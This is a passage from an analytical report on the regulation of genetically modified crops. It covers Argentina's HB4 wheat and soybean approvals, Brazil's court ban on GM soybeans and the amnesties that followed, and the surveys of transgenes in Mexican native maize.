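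The approval depended on Brazil, the main buyer of Argentine wheat. Bioceres's partnership with CONICET could not sell the wheat until it had an import permit from Brazil, according to Bichos de Campo's *El gobierno argentino aclara que el trigo HB4 todavía no está liberado*. Brazil's biosafety commission put the file on its agenda in February 2021 and postponed it month after month, while Argentina's ambassador lobbied for approval. In November 2021 the commission cleared flour milled from the wheat, but not the grain or the seed.

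Brazil's approval of the flour may not have been the permit the resolution required. Brazil buys Argentine wheat mostly as grain and mills it at home, so the approval covered little of the trade. The Argentine ministry at first considered it insufficient and said the wheat was not yet released. Bioceres also held back. It had set five conditions of its own, including approval in important export markets, according to Bichos de Campo's *Bioceres obtuvo el tan ansiado permiso de Brasil para su trigo HB4*. Brazil's millers' association had announced that it would not buy any of the wheat.

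Argentine farmers, grain merchants, millers and exporters all opposed the modified wheat. They feared that customers would refuse ordinary Argentine wheat as well, since nobody could guarantee that the two had been kept apart. The agriculture minister, Julián Domínguez, worked out a compromise under which the seed institute supervised the 52,000 hectares that Bioceres had planted to multiply seed, and each harvested lot had to be certified and stored separately.

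In May 2022 the ministry authorised the wheat, although Brazil had given no further approval in the six months since its decision on flour. Bichos de Campo's *El gen HB4 ya puede usarse en la Argentina* blames politics, and the chronology supports that reading, though officials could argue that permission to import flour met the letter of the condition. Brazil cleared the wheat for planting in March 2023, which removed the legal doubt ten months after the authorisation. The episode exposes a weakness in the conditional policy: the same ministry sets the condition and decides whether a company has met it, so how strictly the condition is applied depends on the minister.

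The permit did not make HB4 wheat a success. El Cronista's *Bioceres abandona la producción de semillas y acuerda con dos empresas argentinas* reports that Bioceres has stopped producing seed and left the wheat to another firm, Natal Seeds. *Court declares GM wheat parent company bankrupt*, from the campaign group GMWatch, reports the bankruptcy and cites an analysis of official data in which HB4 wheat yielded 17 percent less than the national average. That figure compares seed plots with everyone else's fields, so it cannot isolate the gene's effect, but it falls far short of the advantage Bioceres advertised.

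### Soybeans that Europe had not approved

Argentina approved HB4 soybeans in October 2015, at a ceremony during the presidential election campaign. Bichos de Campo reports that officials were in a hurry but still refused to allow planting until China approved the crop, which it did in the spring of 2022, more than six years later. By that November, the EU had not accepted HB4, but regulators in countries that make up 85 percent of the world soybean market had, according to La Nación's *La soja argentina tolerante a sequía ya está aprobada* (2022).

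Argentina exports mostly soybean meal. In the 2024/25 season it shipped 27 million tonnes of meal and 7.3 million tonnes of whole soybeans. Officials had tied the approval to China, the biggest buyer of beans, which would have been sensible for a country that mainly exports beans. They left out the EU, one of the biggest buyers of Argentine meal, which takes roughly a quarter of it.

In early 2026 Dutch authorities began reporting unapproved GM material in South American soymeal. The alerts in the EU's database did not name the event, but Argentina's agriculture ministry said they concerned HB4. *EU flags banned GMOs in Argentine, Brazilian soymeal* (2026), a Reuters report republished by The Cattle Site, counted six alerts by late April.

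| Date of alert | Origin | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February | Brazil | Cargo withdrawn |
| 19 March | Argentina | Cargo withdrawn |
| 14 April | Argentina | Authorities informed |
| 17 April | Argentina | Cargo withdrawn |
| 22 April | Brazil | Authorities informed |
| 27 April | Argentina | No measure yet reported |

Press accounts differ on how many cargoes the Dutch refused. Lugtenburg (2026), in *The Netherlands is sending back six shipments of GMO soy*, reports that all six were turned away, but the database showed only three withdrawals when Reuters checked it. The alerts gave no volumes, so the tonnage can't be calculated from them.

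None of these reports explains how the gene got into the meal. HB4 soybeans were still at the breeding stage in Argentina and covered only a few thousand of the country's roughly 17 million hectares of soybeans, or 0.02 to 0.03 percent. Brazil also had a development programme, which may account for the Brazilian cargoes. Gustavo Idigoras, president of CIARA-CEC, the Argentine chamber of crushers and exporters, suggested that there was no contamination and that the Dutch test, which was not the one Bioceres had patented, produced false positives.

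His members nevertheless acted as if the danger were real. UkrAgroConsult's *Argentina seeks to protect soybean exports after Dutch rejection over GM variety* reports that they mapped every HB4 field and planned to truck the harvest to a single port with no crushing plant, then ship the beans whole to China. Judging by these precautions, some HB4 beans were most likely mixed with others in a truck, a silo or a crushing plant. The exporters promised European buyers "zero presence" while their lobbyists and the government asked the EU to tolerate a small trace. They were probably right to do both, because a sensitive enough test can detect a crop grown on a few thousand hectares in a cargo from almost anywhere in the country.

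The cost is easier to estimate than the cause. Traders price Argentine meal at the Chicago futures price plus or minus a local difference, called the basis. On 27 April, when the news spread, the basis fell to $7 a short ton below Chicago, its lowest since early March, according to S&P Global's *EU GMO detection reports pressure Argentine meal basis, fuel CBOT's rally* (2026). But Chicago prices rose nearly 3 percent that day, partly because traders thought Europe might turn to American meal, and the price of Argentine meal rose by about $5 a short ton. This implies that the discount widened by roughly $4. If that had lasted for a year, it would have cost Argentina about $130 million on its 29.5 million tonnes of expected exports. The advancing harvest was also pushing the basis down, so the news caused only part of the change.

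The discount was small compared with what exporters stood to lose. The EU imported 6.9 million tonnes of Argentine meal in 2024/25, worth about $2.4 billion at the price on 27 April. Five thousand hectares of HB4, at three tonnes a hectare, would have produced a crop worth about $6.5 million at the Chicago price for beans. Risking the larger sum for the smaller makes little sense, and a condition naming the EU would have kept HB4 off the market until the risk was gone.

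In May the Secretaría de Agricultura, Ganadería y Pesca (2026) still listed the alerts among the trade matters it was handling with European authorities, and published accounts do not record a formal settlement. The market shows no lasting damage, however, and European importers had evidently not abandoned Argentina. By late November the price gap between Argentine and Brazilian meal was at its widest in four years, in Argentina's favour, according to El Litoral's *Trigo récord y harina de soja en alza* (2026), which attributes the gap to rising world demand and the approach of the EU's deforestation rules. The condition attached to the Dabeinong soybean in November names the EU, not China.

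### What the critics object to

Many Argentine critics object less to a particular crop than to who decides. Because the rules are resolutions, a ministry can change them without debate in Congress. The public is consulted only on technical points, and the results are not binding. Foreign regulators have more power than Argentine citizens over what Argentines may plant, since a missing approval in China or the European Union can stop a sale. GM food in Argentina also carries no labels. The secretariat argues that labels would raise prices without telling shoppers anything useful about safety.

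Officials defend resolutions as easier to keep up to date. When the Secretaría de Agricultura, Ganadería y Pesca rewrote its procedure for GM microorganisms in June 2026, it cited scientific advances and the need to give applicants clear deadlines (*Resolución 96/2026*). It also noted that CONABIA had agreed to the changes at two meetings the year before. Ease of updating is a fair reason to leave technical detail to the ministry, but it doesn't explain why Congress could not settle the larger questions, such as whether approvals should expire or who is responsible for contaminated exports.

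CONABIA's membership draws sharper criticism. The committee includes experts from private companies as well as universities and public agencies. In 2017 the journalist Darío Aranda reported that 26 of its 34 members either worked for companies in the business or had other conflicts of interest. Critics of the 1996 approval of Monsanto's soybean had already complained about the committee's reliance on industry. In 2009 the journalist Horacio Verbitsky reported in the newspaper *Página/12* that officials had approved the soybean in 81 days, with a file made up mostly of the company's own documents in English.

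The usual reply, which appears in earlier USDA reports on Argentina, is that members serve as individual experts and do not represent their employers. CONABIA also only advises, and officials sign the decision. Defenders can also point to the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization, which has recognised the committee as a reference centre for the safety of GM crops and in 2023 renewed that status until 2027. This recognition is good evidence of the committee's competence but weak evidence of its independence, which is hard for outsiders to check because the list of field trials, and of applications for them, is secret.

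The most heated disputes have been about spraying. All three reviews cover the seed and the grain, while provinces and towns largely decide how close to houses a farmer may spray. Growers spray herbicide-tolerant soybeans during the growing season, often in fields that reach the edge of a town. In Ituzaingó Anexo, a district on the edge of the city of Córdoba, a group of mothers began counting illnesses among their neighbours in the early 2000s and blamed the spraying. In 2012 a criminal court gave a soybean grower and a crop-duster pilot suspended three-year sentences for spraying illegally near the district.

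Officials relied on the available scientific evidence. In 2009 a panel of CONICET scientists reviewed the research on glyphosate and concluded that it posed a low risk to people if users applied it responsibly. Residents complained that users were not doing so and that nobody was checking. The review could not resolve that complaint because it assessed the herbicide under good practice, and CONABIA could not resolve it because its job was to evaluate the plant.

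Courts gave residents more protection from spraying than regulators had. Argentina's General Environment Law of 2002 contains a precautionary principle in nearly the words of Rio's Principle 15. In 2009, judges in Santa Fe province relied on precaution when they banned ground spraying within 800 metres of homes in the town of San Jorge and aerial spraying within 1,500 metres. They also told the provincial government to produce a study of whether the chemicals were harmful. In 2018, a court in neighbouring Entre Ríos set even wider distances around rural schools, but the provincial government later replaced them with much shorter ones.

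## Brazil: a ban that courts imposed and farmers ignored

Brazilian judges also relied on precaution, but they applied it to the crop itself, a decade before the judges in Santa Fe. In 1998 a federal court barred the government from letting anyone sell or plant Monsanto's glyphosate-tolerant soybean. By the time Congress ended the legal fight in 2005, most soybean farmers in Rio Grande do Sul, the southern state that borders Argentina, were growing the crop anyway.

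### The commission and the court

Brazil had a biosafety law before any company asked to sell a GM crop there. Under *Lei 8.974 de 05/01/1995* (1995), anyone who released a GM organism against the rules faced one to three years in prison. Congress's version of the law also set up a technical commission, CTNBio, but the president vetoed those two articles. That December, the government created the commission within the science ministry through the Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 1.752, de 20.12.95* (1995).

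The decree also let CTNBio decide whether a GM crop needed an environmental impact study. Brazil's constitution requires such a study before any activity that could significantly degrade the environment. Nobody had settled whether a commission created by decree could declare that a new crop posed no such risk.

In June 1998 Monsanto became the first company to apply for a commercial release, according to the environmental group Pick-upau. CTNBio cleared the soybean in September, although two scientists who reviewed the file, Eliana Fontes and Edvaldo Vilela, had found it inadequate. The file described how the soybean behaved in the United States, while the Brazilian trials tested how well the herbicide worked rather than how the crop affected its surroundings.

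The consumer institute IDEC sued, and Greenpeace, which had gone to court in December 1997 to stop imports of American GM soybeans, joined the case. So did IBAMA, the federal environment agency, even though that meant suing its own government. The case number dates from 1998, and Pesticide Action Network (1998) reported that November that the court had already forbidden the government to authorise planting or sale, although Yagci (2016), in *Managing the Agricultural Biotechnology Revolution*, dates the court action to 1999.

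On 10 August 1999 Judge Antônio Souza Prudente gave a fuller judgment. *La resistencia a los transgénicos y los movimientos sociales* (Ribeiro, 1999) counts it as the third time a court had blocked the soybean. The judge later set out its terms in *Tutela mandamental-inibitória do risco ambiental*. Monsanto and its subsidiary Monsoy had to submit an impact study, prepared by an impartial team that IBAMA would assemble. They could not sell seed until the government had issued rules on biosafety and labelling. Meanwhile they could plant only for tests, in a marked and contained area, and could not sell what they harvested. The judgment barred four ministers from issuing any permit. Anyone who disobeyed would pay ten minimum wages a day, roughly $700 at the time.

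Prudente treated precaution as a constitutional duty and called Monsanto's request greedy and monopolistic. The order was more precise than the Wingspread Statement. It put the burden of proof on the company and specified which study would meet it, but not what the study had to find.

The court ban was weak because it bound only the federal government and two companies, the defendants in the case, and none of them was planting smuggled seed. Farmers who planted it were breaking the 1995 law, but only police, inspectors and prosecutors could enforce that law against them.

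An appeals court upheld the judgment in 2000. The following July the agriculture minister announced that farmers could legally plant the soybean in the coming season, according to Lewis, a correspondent for the trade site just-food. Greenpeace reported that a judge warned that approval would be a crime and would set the ministry against the courts, and the permit was never issued. An appeals judge, Selene Maria de Almeida, later sided with Monsanto. The main farm lobby called her ruling the crop's "liberation", while IDEC's director told IPS that the victory was Pyrrhic. In 2004 the appeals court held that CTNBio had the authority to decide, but the original injunction still stood, so the legal commentary site O Eco concluded that planting was still, in theory, forbidden.

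### Seed from across the border

Smuggling of GM soybean seed began before the ban. Agência Brasil's *Over 10% of Brazilian soybeans are genetically modified* (March 2003) reported that some farmers in Rio Grande do Sul had been using GM seed from Argentina for six years, or since about 1997. The court's ban prevented a legal market from replacing the black market, which already existed.

Soybeans were easy to smuggle. Because they mostly self-pollinate, grain kept from the harvest grows into the same herbicide-tolerant crop. A farmer who sows 60 kilograms on one hectare and harvests 2.4 tonnes has enough seed for 40 hectares the next year and 1,600 the year after. Once a few truckloads had crossed the border, stopping further trucks would have made little difference.

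The Argentine varieties also suited the climate of southern Brazil. Yagci notes that adapting them to the tropical fields further north would have taken some years. Farmers liked the simpler weed control, and at first they paid Monsanto nothing for the gene.

The state government's opposition did not stop the farmers. Olívio Dutra, the governor from the left-wing Workers' Party, declared Rio Grande do Sul GM-free in 1999 and began a certification scheme for conventional soybeans, which fetched a premium in Europe. But the farmers were numerous and produced much of the state's income, and Lewis judged in 2003 that jailing or fining thousands of them was politically impossible. GMWatch's *Brazilian state impounds cargos of transgenic soy* (2003) recorded that at least one state seized cargoes that year, but this enforcement came very late and targeted trucks rather than fields.

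### Counting a crop that officially did not exist

Estimates of the illegal crop vary widely, mostly because people measured different things. Pimenta's doctoral thesis, *Detecção de transgênicos em soja e produtos derivados no Brasil* (2003), contains the only DNA tests among them and also includes the seed trade's own calculation. The agriculture ministry published figures for two harvests, the second of which Inf'OGM reported. Agência Brasil's *GM soybean controversy* (2004) gives a forecast for the third harvest from an agronomist advising the Workers' Party in the state assembly.

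| Season | Estimate | How it was made |
|---|---|---|
| 2002/03 | About 6 of 49 million tonnes nationally, or 12 percent | Agriculture ministry's estimate |
| 2002/03 | About 68 percent of the soybean area in Rio Grande do Sul | Seed trade's inference from falling sales of certified seed |
| 2002/03 | 19.7 percent of seed samples in Rio Grande do Sul, none in three other states | Pimenta's DNA tests of 2,466 samples |
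| 2003/04 | 13.2 percent of the national soybean area, 8.2 percent of the tonnage | Agriculture ministry's report after farmers could declare the crop |
| 2004/05 | 90 percent of the harvest in Rio Grande do Sul | Agronomist's forecast before sowing |

The seed trade's association estimated the GM share indirectly but sensibly, reckoning that inspected or certified seed would cover only a quarter of the state's soybean area and that 90 percent of the rest was GM. That puts the GM share of the whole area at 67.5 percent, close to the 70 percent that Pimenta quotes from another source. But the 90 percent is a guess. If only 70 percent of the rest was GM, the overall share falls to about 53 percent.

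Pimenta's much lower result does not contradict this. The samples from Rio Grande do Sul were seed that growers had sent to a laboratory, mainly to have it inspected or certified. Farmers replanting smuggled grain had little reason to send any, so the tests missed most of the illegal crop. Even so, almost a fifth of the samples were GM.

The three other states, Mato Grosso, Paraná and Minas Gerais, had no positives among 1,491 samples. Most of those were also inspected seed, so they provide little evidence about smuggled grain. But in Paraná, technicians took seed straight from planting machines on 208 farms and found no positives.

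The ministry's two percentages for 2003/04 differ because GM fields yielded about 1.5 tonnes a hectare, against 2.5 for the rest of the country's soybeans. The gene was not necessarily the cause, since 88 percent of the GM harvest came from one state in a bad year. Melgarejo, in *A soja transgênica no Rio Grande do Sul*, attributes the low yield to weather, unsuitable seed and planting on marginal land.

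It seems that roughly two-thirds of Rio Grande do Sul's soybeans were GM by 2003 and an even larger share two years later, while the national share was around one-eighth.

### Three amnesties

China forced the Brazilian government to admit that farmers were growing GM soybeans. In January 2003, Lewis reports, Chinese officials rejected Brazil's request to expand soybean exports because Brazil could not document that its GM soybeans were safe. The government could not easily provide that documentation because, officially, Brazil did not grow GM soybeans.

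Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva became president in January 2003 after campaigning on a promise to support a moratorium on GM crops. His environment minister, Marina Silva, opposed selling the soybeans. On 26 March Lula nevertheless signed Provisional Measure 113, which allowed farmers to sell the 2002/03 harvest until 31 January 2004. A provisional measure has the force of law at once but lapses unless Congress approves it within a few months. The measure came with a warning that later crops would have to obey the existing law.

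The warning held for six months, until 25 September 2003, when the government issued Provisional Measure 131 just before sowing began. It let farmers plant GM soybeans saved from their own harvest if they signed a declaration accepting responsibility for the crop, but barred them from selling the grain as seed. About 81,000 farmers signed. Provisional Measure 223 renewed the permission on 14 October 2004, the day before the sowing season opened in Rio Grande do Sul.

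The first measure therefore legalised a crop already growing or harvested, but the second and third legalised crops that nobody had yet sown. *Transgênicos expõem embate entre mercado e pesquisa* (Jorge, 2003), a report in the University of Campinas newspaper, described the growers' tactic as a fait accompli. Prudente argued that a president has no power to undo a court's judgment by decree, and that those who did so should answer for it before the Senate and the Supreme Court.

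### What the 2005 law decided

Congress settled the question with Law 11.105, signed on 24 March 2005. Article 1 lists the precautionary principle among the law's guidelines, but the later articles are largely permissive (Presidência da República, *Lei nº 11.105, de 24 de março de 2005*, 2005).

CTNBio judges the safety of each GM organism case by case, for research and for commercial use, and its technical decision binds every other federal body. Its 27 members must hold doctorates. Twelve are specialists in human health, animals, plants or the environment, nine represent ministries, and six come from lists drawn up by civil society organisations. Article 11 still reserves a seat for a specialist in consumer protection, although Yagci writes that the law removed the seat for consumers. Consumer groups did lose the chance to send someone without a doctorate.

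The National Biosafety Council (CNBS), made up of eleven ministers, can take over any application for commercial use and make the final decision. If CTNBio asks, the council can also consider whether a release is socially and economically desirable or in the national interest. Ministries that disagree with a commercial approval have 30 days to appeal to the council.

The council has rarely used these powers. In 2008 the health and environment agencies appealed against two GM maize approvals, and the ministers upheld the approvals by seven votes to four. That June the council chose to leave questions of safety to CTNBio. Yagci says the council lost its role then, but Article 8 still lets the ministers take over a case.

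IBAMA, the environment ministry's agency, lost the power it had gone to court to defend. Under Article 16, it can require a licence only if CTNBio finds that the organism could significantly degrade the environment, and CTNBio's finding is final. IBAMA then has 120 days to issue its registration or licence, and may not add safety requirements. Article 39 also exempts most GM crops from the pesticide law, which opponents had tried to apply to insect-resistant plants.

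O Eco argued that none of this was new, since the 1995 law already told ministries to follow CTNBio's conclusive opinion. The government had always claimed this too. But courts had disputed the claim for years, and after 2005 opponents could no longer win simply by showing that the commission had relied on a decree.

The soybean never had to meet Prudente's requirement for an impact study. Congress made the provisional seed registrations permanent, authorised the sale of registered glyphosate-tolerant varieties and again allowed farmers to sow their saved grain. Published accounts mention no completed study.

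Approvals of new crops remained slow for two years because an implementing decree required two-thirds of CTNBio's members, 18 of 27, to vote for a commercial release. Sceptics could usually block one. In March 2007 a new law lowered the requirement to an absolute majority of 14. The commission approved its first GM maize soon afterwards, nine years after receiving the application, according to Yagci.

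### The Supreme Court and the label

In 2005 the prosecutor-general, Cláudio Fonteles, asked the Supreme Court to strike down more than twenty provisions of the new law, including, according to Brasil de Fato, CTNBio's exclusive power to waive impact studies. Eighteen years later, in 2023, a majority upheld the provisions on GM organisms, which meant that Congress could let a technical commission decide when a study is needed. By then GM varieties covered nearly all of Brazil's soybean fields, so a contrary ruling would have been very hard to carry out.

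Critics still oppose the law. For its twentieth anniversary, a group that includes more than twenty former CTNBio members published a manifesto against it, Brasil de Fato (2025) reported.

Labelling rules came earlier and developed separately. A decree of July 2001 required labels on packaged food with more than 4 percent GM content. In April 2003, a month after the first amnesty, a second decree lowered the threshold to 1 percent and extended the requirement to unpackaged food, animal feed, and meat and milk from animals that had eaten GM feed. The justice ministry then chose the symbol, a black T in a yellow triangle. Article 40 of the 2005 law made labelling a statutory requirement, both for food that contains GM crops and for food made from them. Soybean oil therefore needs a label even though refining removes nearly all the DNA.

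Labeling lagged behind the rule. Brassart (2003), in *BRESIL*, reports that products from the first pardoned harvest had to carry labels, but that the president of the state's farmers' federation admitted the GM soybeans were already mixed with the rest. Large soybean oil makers put the triangle on their bottles only after prosecutors in São Paulo took them to court. Still, Brazilian shoppers got a label that Argentine shoppers don't have.

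### Did the ban fail?

Because the ban was not enforced, it stopped only the people who obeyed it. Monsanto could not sell its seed, and the public research corporation Embrapa could not release the varieties it had developed with the company. Growers of certified seed lost customers to neighbours who supplied saved grain. The farmers who broke the ban kept planting, and officials could neither inspect their fields nor collect data from them.

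The ban's critics are plainly right that it went unenforced in Rio Grande do Sul, but nationally it did much more than its reputation suggests. Pimenta puts the GM share of Argentina's soybean area in 2003 at 90 to 100 percent, whereas about seven-eighths of Brazil's crop was still conventional after five growing seasons under court orders. This was partly because Argentine varieties did poorly in the tropics, but the ban also kept Monsanto and Embrapa from selling varieties that would have done well there.

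The critics also say that illegal planting left the government no choice. In March 2003 that was nearly true. Six million tonnes of soybeans would have been worth about $1.3 billion at the value per tonne in the ministry's report on the next harvest, and destroying them would have ruined many farmers in the president's political base. The government had more choice about the second amnesty, because the seed had not yet been planted, but it still had few alternatives. If certified seed covered only a quarter of the state's soybean land, there was probably not enough legal seed to replace the rest.

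Other farmers lost a choice too. In April 2003 small farmers and conventional growers gathered outside Monsanto's offices in Porto Alegre, the state capital, to demand that GM soybeans be kept apart from theirs and that someone compensate them for their losses (India Environment Portal's *Seeds of trouble* (2003)). They accused the company and the state farm federation of creating the black market, but neither the dates nor the lack of rules on saved seed in the law can prove this.

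The amnesties rewarded farmers who had broken the law. They kept the savings and gained legal status, while farmers who had obeyed had paid for certified seed and got nothing in return. Monsanto benefited too, because once the grain was legal, it could start charging fees when farmers delivered their harvest. It also ran advertisements praising the pioneering spirit of the state's farmers. A regional appeals court later ruled that the advertisements were misleading and abusive, in *Apelação Cível Nº 5002685-22.2010.404.7104/RS*.

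Farmers seem to have concluded that illegal planting would be forgiven. In November 2005 a state deputy complained to prosecutors about GM maize on sale in Rio Grande do Sul, apparently from Argentina, when Brazil had approved no GM maize. Nearly a quarter of the seed tested was GM, and a buyer said that a new load arrived every week (Inf'OGM (2005)). Seed from one shop is weak evidence of a trend, but such sales are to be expected after three amnesties in a row. The amnesties did have a benefit, because the declarations farmers signed gave the ministry its first usable record of who was growing GM soy and where.

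Defenders of the ban reply that the delay gave Brazil a proper statute, labels and a public debate. Elected legislators in Brazil, unlike in Argentina, voted on who decides on GM crops, and CTNBio must publish its agenda, minutes and opinions. The court also contributed to labelling, since the judge had made labelling rules a condition of sale.

A 2001 survey found that 67 percent of Brazilians wanted GM planting prohibited, though the figure may be high because Greenpeace commissioned the survey. Congress nevertheless voted firmly to allow it, a change Yagci credits to pressure from soybean growers and support from leading scientists. The law also ended the compulsory impact study that the plaintiffs had gone to court for.

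The defence is weakest on learning, because waiting has option value only if it produces new information. Brazil waited more than six years without obtaining the study the court had ordered. Officials could not openly study the millions of hectares already growing in the country, because they had to treat the crop as illegal or absent. Herbicide spraying was a particular gap. In 2003 IDEC sued the federal government and the state for failing to police the herbicides used on GM soybeans, a case described in *Ativismo judicial nas lutas da sociedade civil contra os transgênicos* (2013). Yagci notes that regulators raised the permitted glyphosate residue in soybeans fiftyfold only after the crop was legal.

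So the ban failed to do what the judge intended, which was to have the crop assessed before farmers spread it. The statute and the labels that came out of it were worth having, but Congress could have passed both without a black market. Enforcement would have been easiest at the start, when few farms had the seed. Farmers sell soybeans through a limited number of cooperatives and grain merchants, and a DNA test could identify the gene in a handful of beans. Inspectors who tested deliveries in 1999 would have faced hundreds or a few thousand growers, compared with the 81,000 who had signed their names by 2004.

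## Mexico: keeping modified maize out of the place where maize began

Testing deliveries at cooperatives and grain merchants might have stopped Brazil's illegal soybeans, but it would not have worked for Mexican maize. Most small farmers in Mexico grow maize to eat, sell any surplus nearby and keep the best ears for seed, so much of the crop never passes a point where an inspector could test it. Since 1998 Mexico's governments and judges have tried to keep GM maize out of the country's fields by withholding permits, then through court orders, decrees and finally a constitutional amendment. Over the same years Mexico became one of the biggest foreign buyers of American maize, nearly all of it GM.

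### Why a centre of origin changes the question

People in southern Mexico bred maize from a wild grass, teosinte, roughly 9,000 years ago, and the two can still cross. In *Local and Regional Dynamics of Native Maize Seed Lot Use*, Ayala-Angulo, González and colleagues (2023) count 59 races, or broad families of similar varieties, in Mexico, and thousands of varieties within them. Farms smaller than five hectares make up 75 to 80 percent of the maize land, and most of them plant native varieties. Breeders elsewhere use the same varieties for traits such as drought tolerance, so Ceccam, a Mexican research centre that campaigns against GM maize, argues that the ban protects a resource for the whole world.

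Wind carries maize pollen, so every kernel on an ear can have a different father, and a gene in one field reaches neighbouring fields in small amounts each season. It travels further in traded seed, especially when a farmer loses a harvest to drought and has to find seed elsewhere. Seed companies supply only about a quarter of the maize seed that Mexican farmers plant (Piñeyro-Nelson, van Heerwaarden and colleagues, 2009, *Transgenes in Mexican maize*).

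American maize growers buy fresh seed every spring, so a stray gene leaves the farm with the harvest. Regulators in the United States can therefore assess whether a genetic modification is safe while a company sells it, and can expect the gene to disappear from the fields once sales stop. In Oaxaca, a mountainous southern state with 35 native races of maize, farmers save seed from the harvest to plant the next year, so Mexican regulators have to assess what a gene will do in seed that nobody sells or can recall.

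The same openness makes it hard to describe native maize as untouched, since farmers have been crossing it with commercial hybrids, deliberately or not, for about sixty years. Anyone who argues for treating modified maize differently has to explain why an inserted gene is worse than the thousands of ordinary genes that came in with the hybrids.

### Six ears from Oaxaca

The agriculture ministry allowed small trials of GM maize from 1993. In 1998 it stopped granting permits for trials and commercial planting, to keep the modified genes out of native varieties and their wild relatives. No law forbade the crop, so this was a de facto moratorium. Grain imports from the United States continued, and a growing share was GM.

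In November 2001 David Quist and Ignacio Chapela, of the University of California, Berkeley, reported in *Nature* that engineered genes had got into native Mexican maize anyway. They had tested six ears of native maize collected the year before in the Sierra Juárez, in northern Oaxaca. Four contained the 35S promoter, a stretch of DNA from a cauliflower virus that engineers use to switch on inserted genes. They used the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen piece of DNA until even a trace can be detected. Its weakness is that it also copies traces of laboratory contamination.

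Quist and Chapela also made a bolder claim, that the inserted DNA sat in many different places in the maize genome and seemed to have broken up. They based this on a variant of PCR that copies the DNA on either side of a known piece. If they were right, inserted genes would behave unpredictably after a few generations of crossing. In April 2002 two groups of critics replied in *Nature* that the supposed neighbouring sequences looked like ordinary maize DNA, which the procedure had copied by mistake. The editor wrote in a note beside the exchange that the evidence was "not sufficient to justify the publication of the original paper".

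*Nature* did not retract the paper. The critics had good grounds for rejecting its claim about scattered genes, but most of them did not dispute that the ears could contain inserted DNA, as Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues point out. The claim of inserted DNA rested on six ears, too few to show how common the genes were.

Indigenous communities in Oaxaca, together with Greenpeace and other groups, took the matter to the Commission for Environmental Cooperation, which Canada, Mexico and the United States had created alongside their 1994 trade agreement. Its 2004 report, *Maize and Biodiversity*, concluded that inserted genes had entered some native varieties, most likely because farmers had planted imported grain. The commission's advisers recommended that Mexico keep the moratorium and have imported grain milled at the border so that it could not be planted. The United States government rejected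 the report.

### Why the surveys disagree

In 2005 Sol Ortiz-García and colleagues published by far the largest search up to that time in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They tested more than 150,000 seeds from the Sierra Juárez and found no inserted DNA. In 2009 George Dyer and colleagues reported proteins made by inserted genes in a nationwide sample of farmers' seed, and Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues confirmed inserted DNA in Oaxaca. The most recent large survey is by Ayala-Angulo and colleagues.

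| Seed collected | Survey | Sample | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Quist and Chapela | 6 ears, Sierra Juárez | PCR | 4 ears positive |
| 2001 | Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues | 1,867 seedlings from 23 localities, mostly in Oaxaca | PCR, repeated in two laboratories | 21 seedlings (1.1 percent), from 3 localities |
| 2002 | Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues | 682 ears from 9 localities in Oaxaca | PCR on pooled seed | None |
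| About 2002 | Dyer and colleagues | Farmers' seed stocks nationwide | Antibody test for two proteins | 3.1 and 1.8 percent of samples |
| 2003 and 2004 | Ortiz-García and colleagues | 153,746 seeds from 125 fields, Sierra Juárez | PCR on pooled seed | None |
| 2004 | Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues | 300 leaves from each of 60 fields, in two localities already positive in 2001 | PCR on pooled leaves | 11 fields |
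| 2017 and 2018 | Ayala-Angulo and colleagues | Seed from 906 farmers in three states | PCR on pooled seed | 2 percent of seed lots in Mexico City, 7 in Oaxaca, 13 in Chiapas |

Part of the disagreement comes from where researchers sampled. If one farmer plants imported grain carrying inserted genes, the genes will be common in that field, less common next door and absent from most of the district. The usual formula for planning a survey assumes that they are spread evenly. Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues simulated villages in which stray seed arrives on a few farms, and assumed that one gene copy in 5,000 was an inserted one. If the genes had been spread evenly, the 2003 sample would have had a 99 percent chance of detecting them. With realistic clustering and pollination, the chance fell to 65 percent, and for the larger 2004 sample to 92 percent.

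If the two samples were independent, the chance that both missed the genes was 0.35 × 0.08, or about 3 percent. Clustering can therefore explain the empty result only if the genes were rarer than one copy in 5,000, which is quite possible. Both teams can be right if most villages in the Sierra Juárez had no inserted genes and a few had some. The 2004 result suggests this, because Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues returned to places that had tested positive.

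Laboratory testing was another source of trouble. Piñeyro-Nelson and colleagues sent ten positive leaf samples to Genetic ID, an American testing company that had also worked on the Ortiz-García survey. The company at first reported nine as negative because the signal was fainter than it expected from a GM plant. It also missed two of three leaf samples from plants known to be GM. It detected one GM seed in a thousand in pooled seed, which the Ortiz-García survey used, so the failures with leaves do not discredit that survey. Scientists at Genetic ID replied in the same journal that the evidence for inserted genes was insufficient.

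Readers on both sides have also looked at who did the research, though that does not show whether the seed contained modified genes. Elena Álvarez-Buylla, a senior figure in the surveys that found such genes, ran Mexico's national science council from 2018 to 2024 and was a leading defender of the government's restrictions. Ortiz-García later headed the secretariat of the federal biosafety commission, which supporters of the restrictions considered too friendly to the industry.

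The high figures for 2017 and 2018 need careful interpretation. A seed lot counts as positive if a pooled sample contains any detectable trace, so a rate of 13 percent of lots in Chiapas does not mean that 13 percent of the plants were modified. Farmers there described 22 percent of their samples as hybrids, so some of the positive lots may not have been native maize. For Oaxaca, the paper's own regional counts come to 33 positive samples out of 639, which is 5 percent, not 7. The laboratory could match only a handful of positives to the three commercial events it named. Its most frequent finding was a DNA sequence that genetic engineers take from the soil bacterium *Agrobacterium*, so some of those signals may come from the bacterium itself. Ayala-Angulo and colleagues think it more likely that the samples contained events they had no test for.

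Inserted genes are almost certainly present at low levels in some native maize. Nobody knows whether they are becoming more common, because the surveys used different tests in different places. Agapito‐Tenfen, Lopez and colleagues (2017), in *Transgene flow in Mexican maize revisited*, attribute the mix of positive and negative results to the lack of harmonised methods. Mexico has had a reason to measure gene flow since 1998 but still has no series of comparable surveys, which is a serious failing in a policy justified by uncertainty.

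### What a stray gene would do

A native variety that picks up one inserted gene still has its other 40,000 or so genes and will usually look, grow and taste as before. The advisers to the Commission for Environmental Cooperation saw no reason to expect an inserted gene to reduce the diversity of native maize more than a gene from an ordinary hybrid would. Native varieties are disappearing for other reasons. Ayala-Angulo and colleagues list farmers switching to hybrids, families leaving the land, soil erosion and erratic rain. Eating native maize that carries an inserted gene adds little to anyone's exposure, since the imported grain contains the same genetic modifications.

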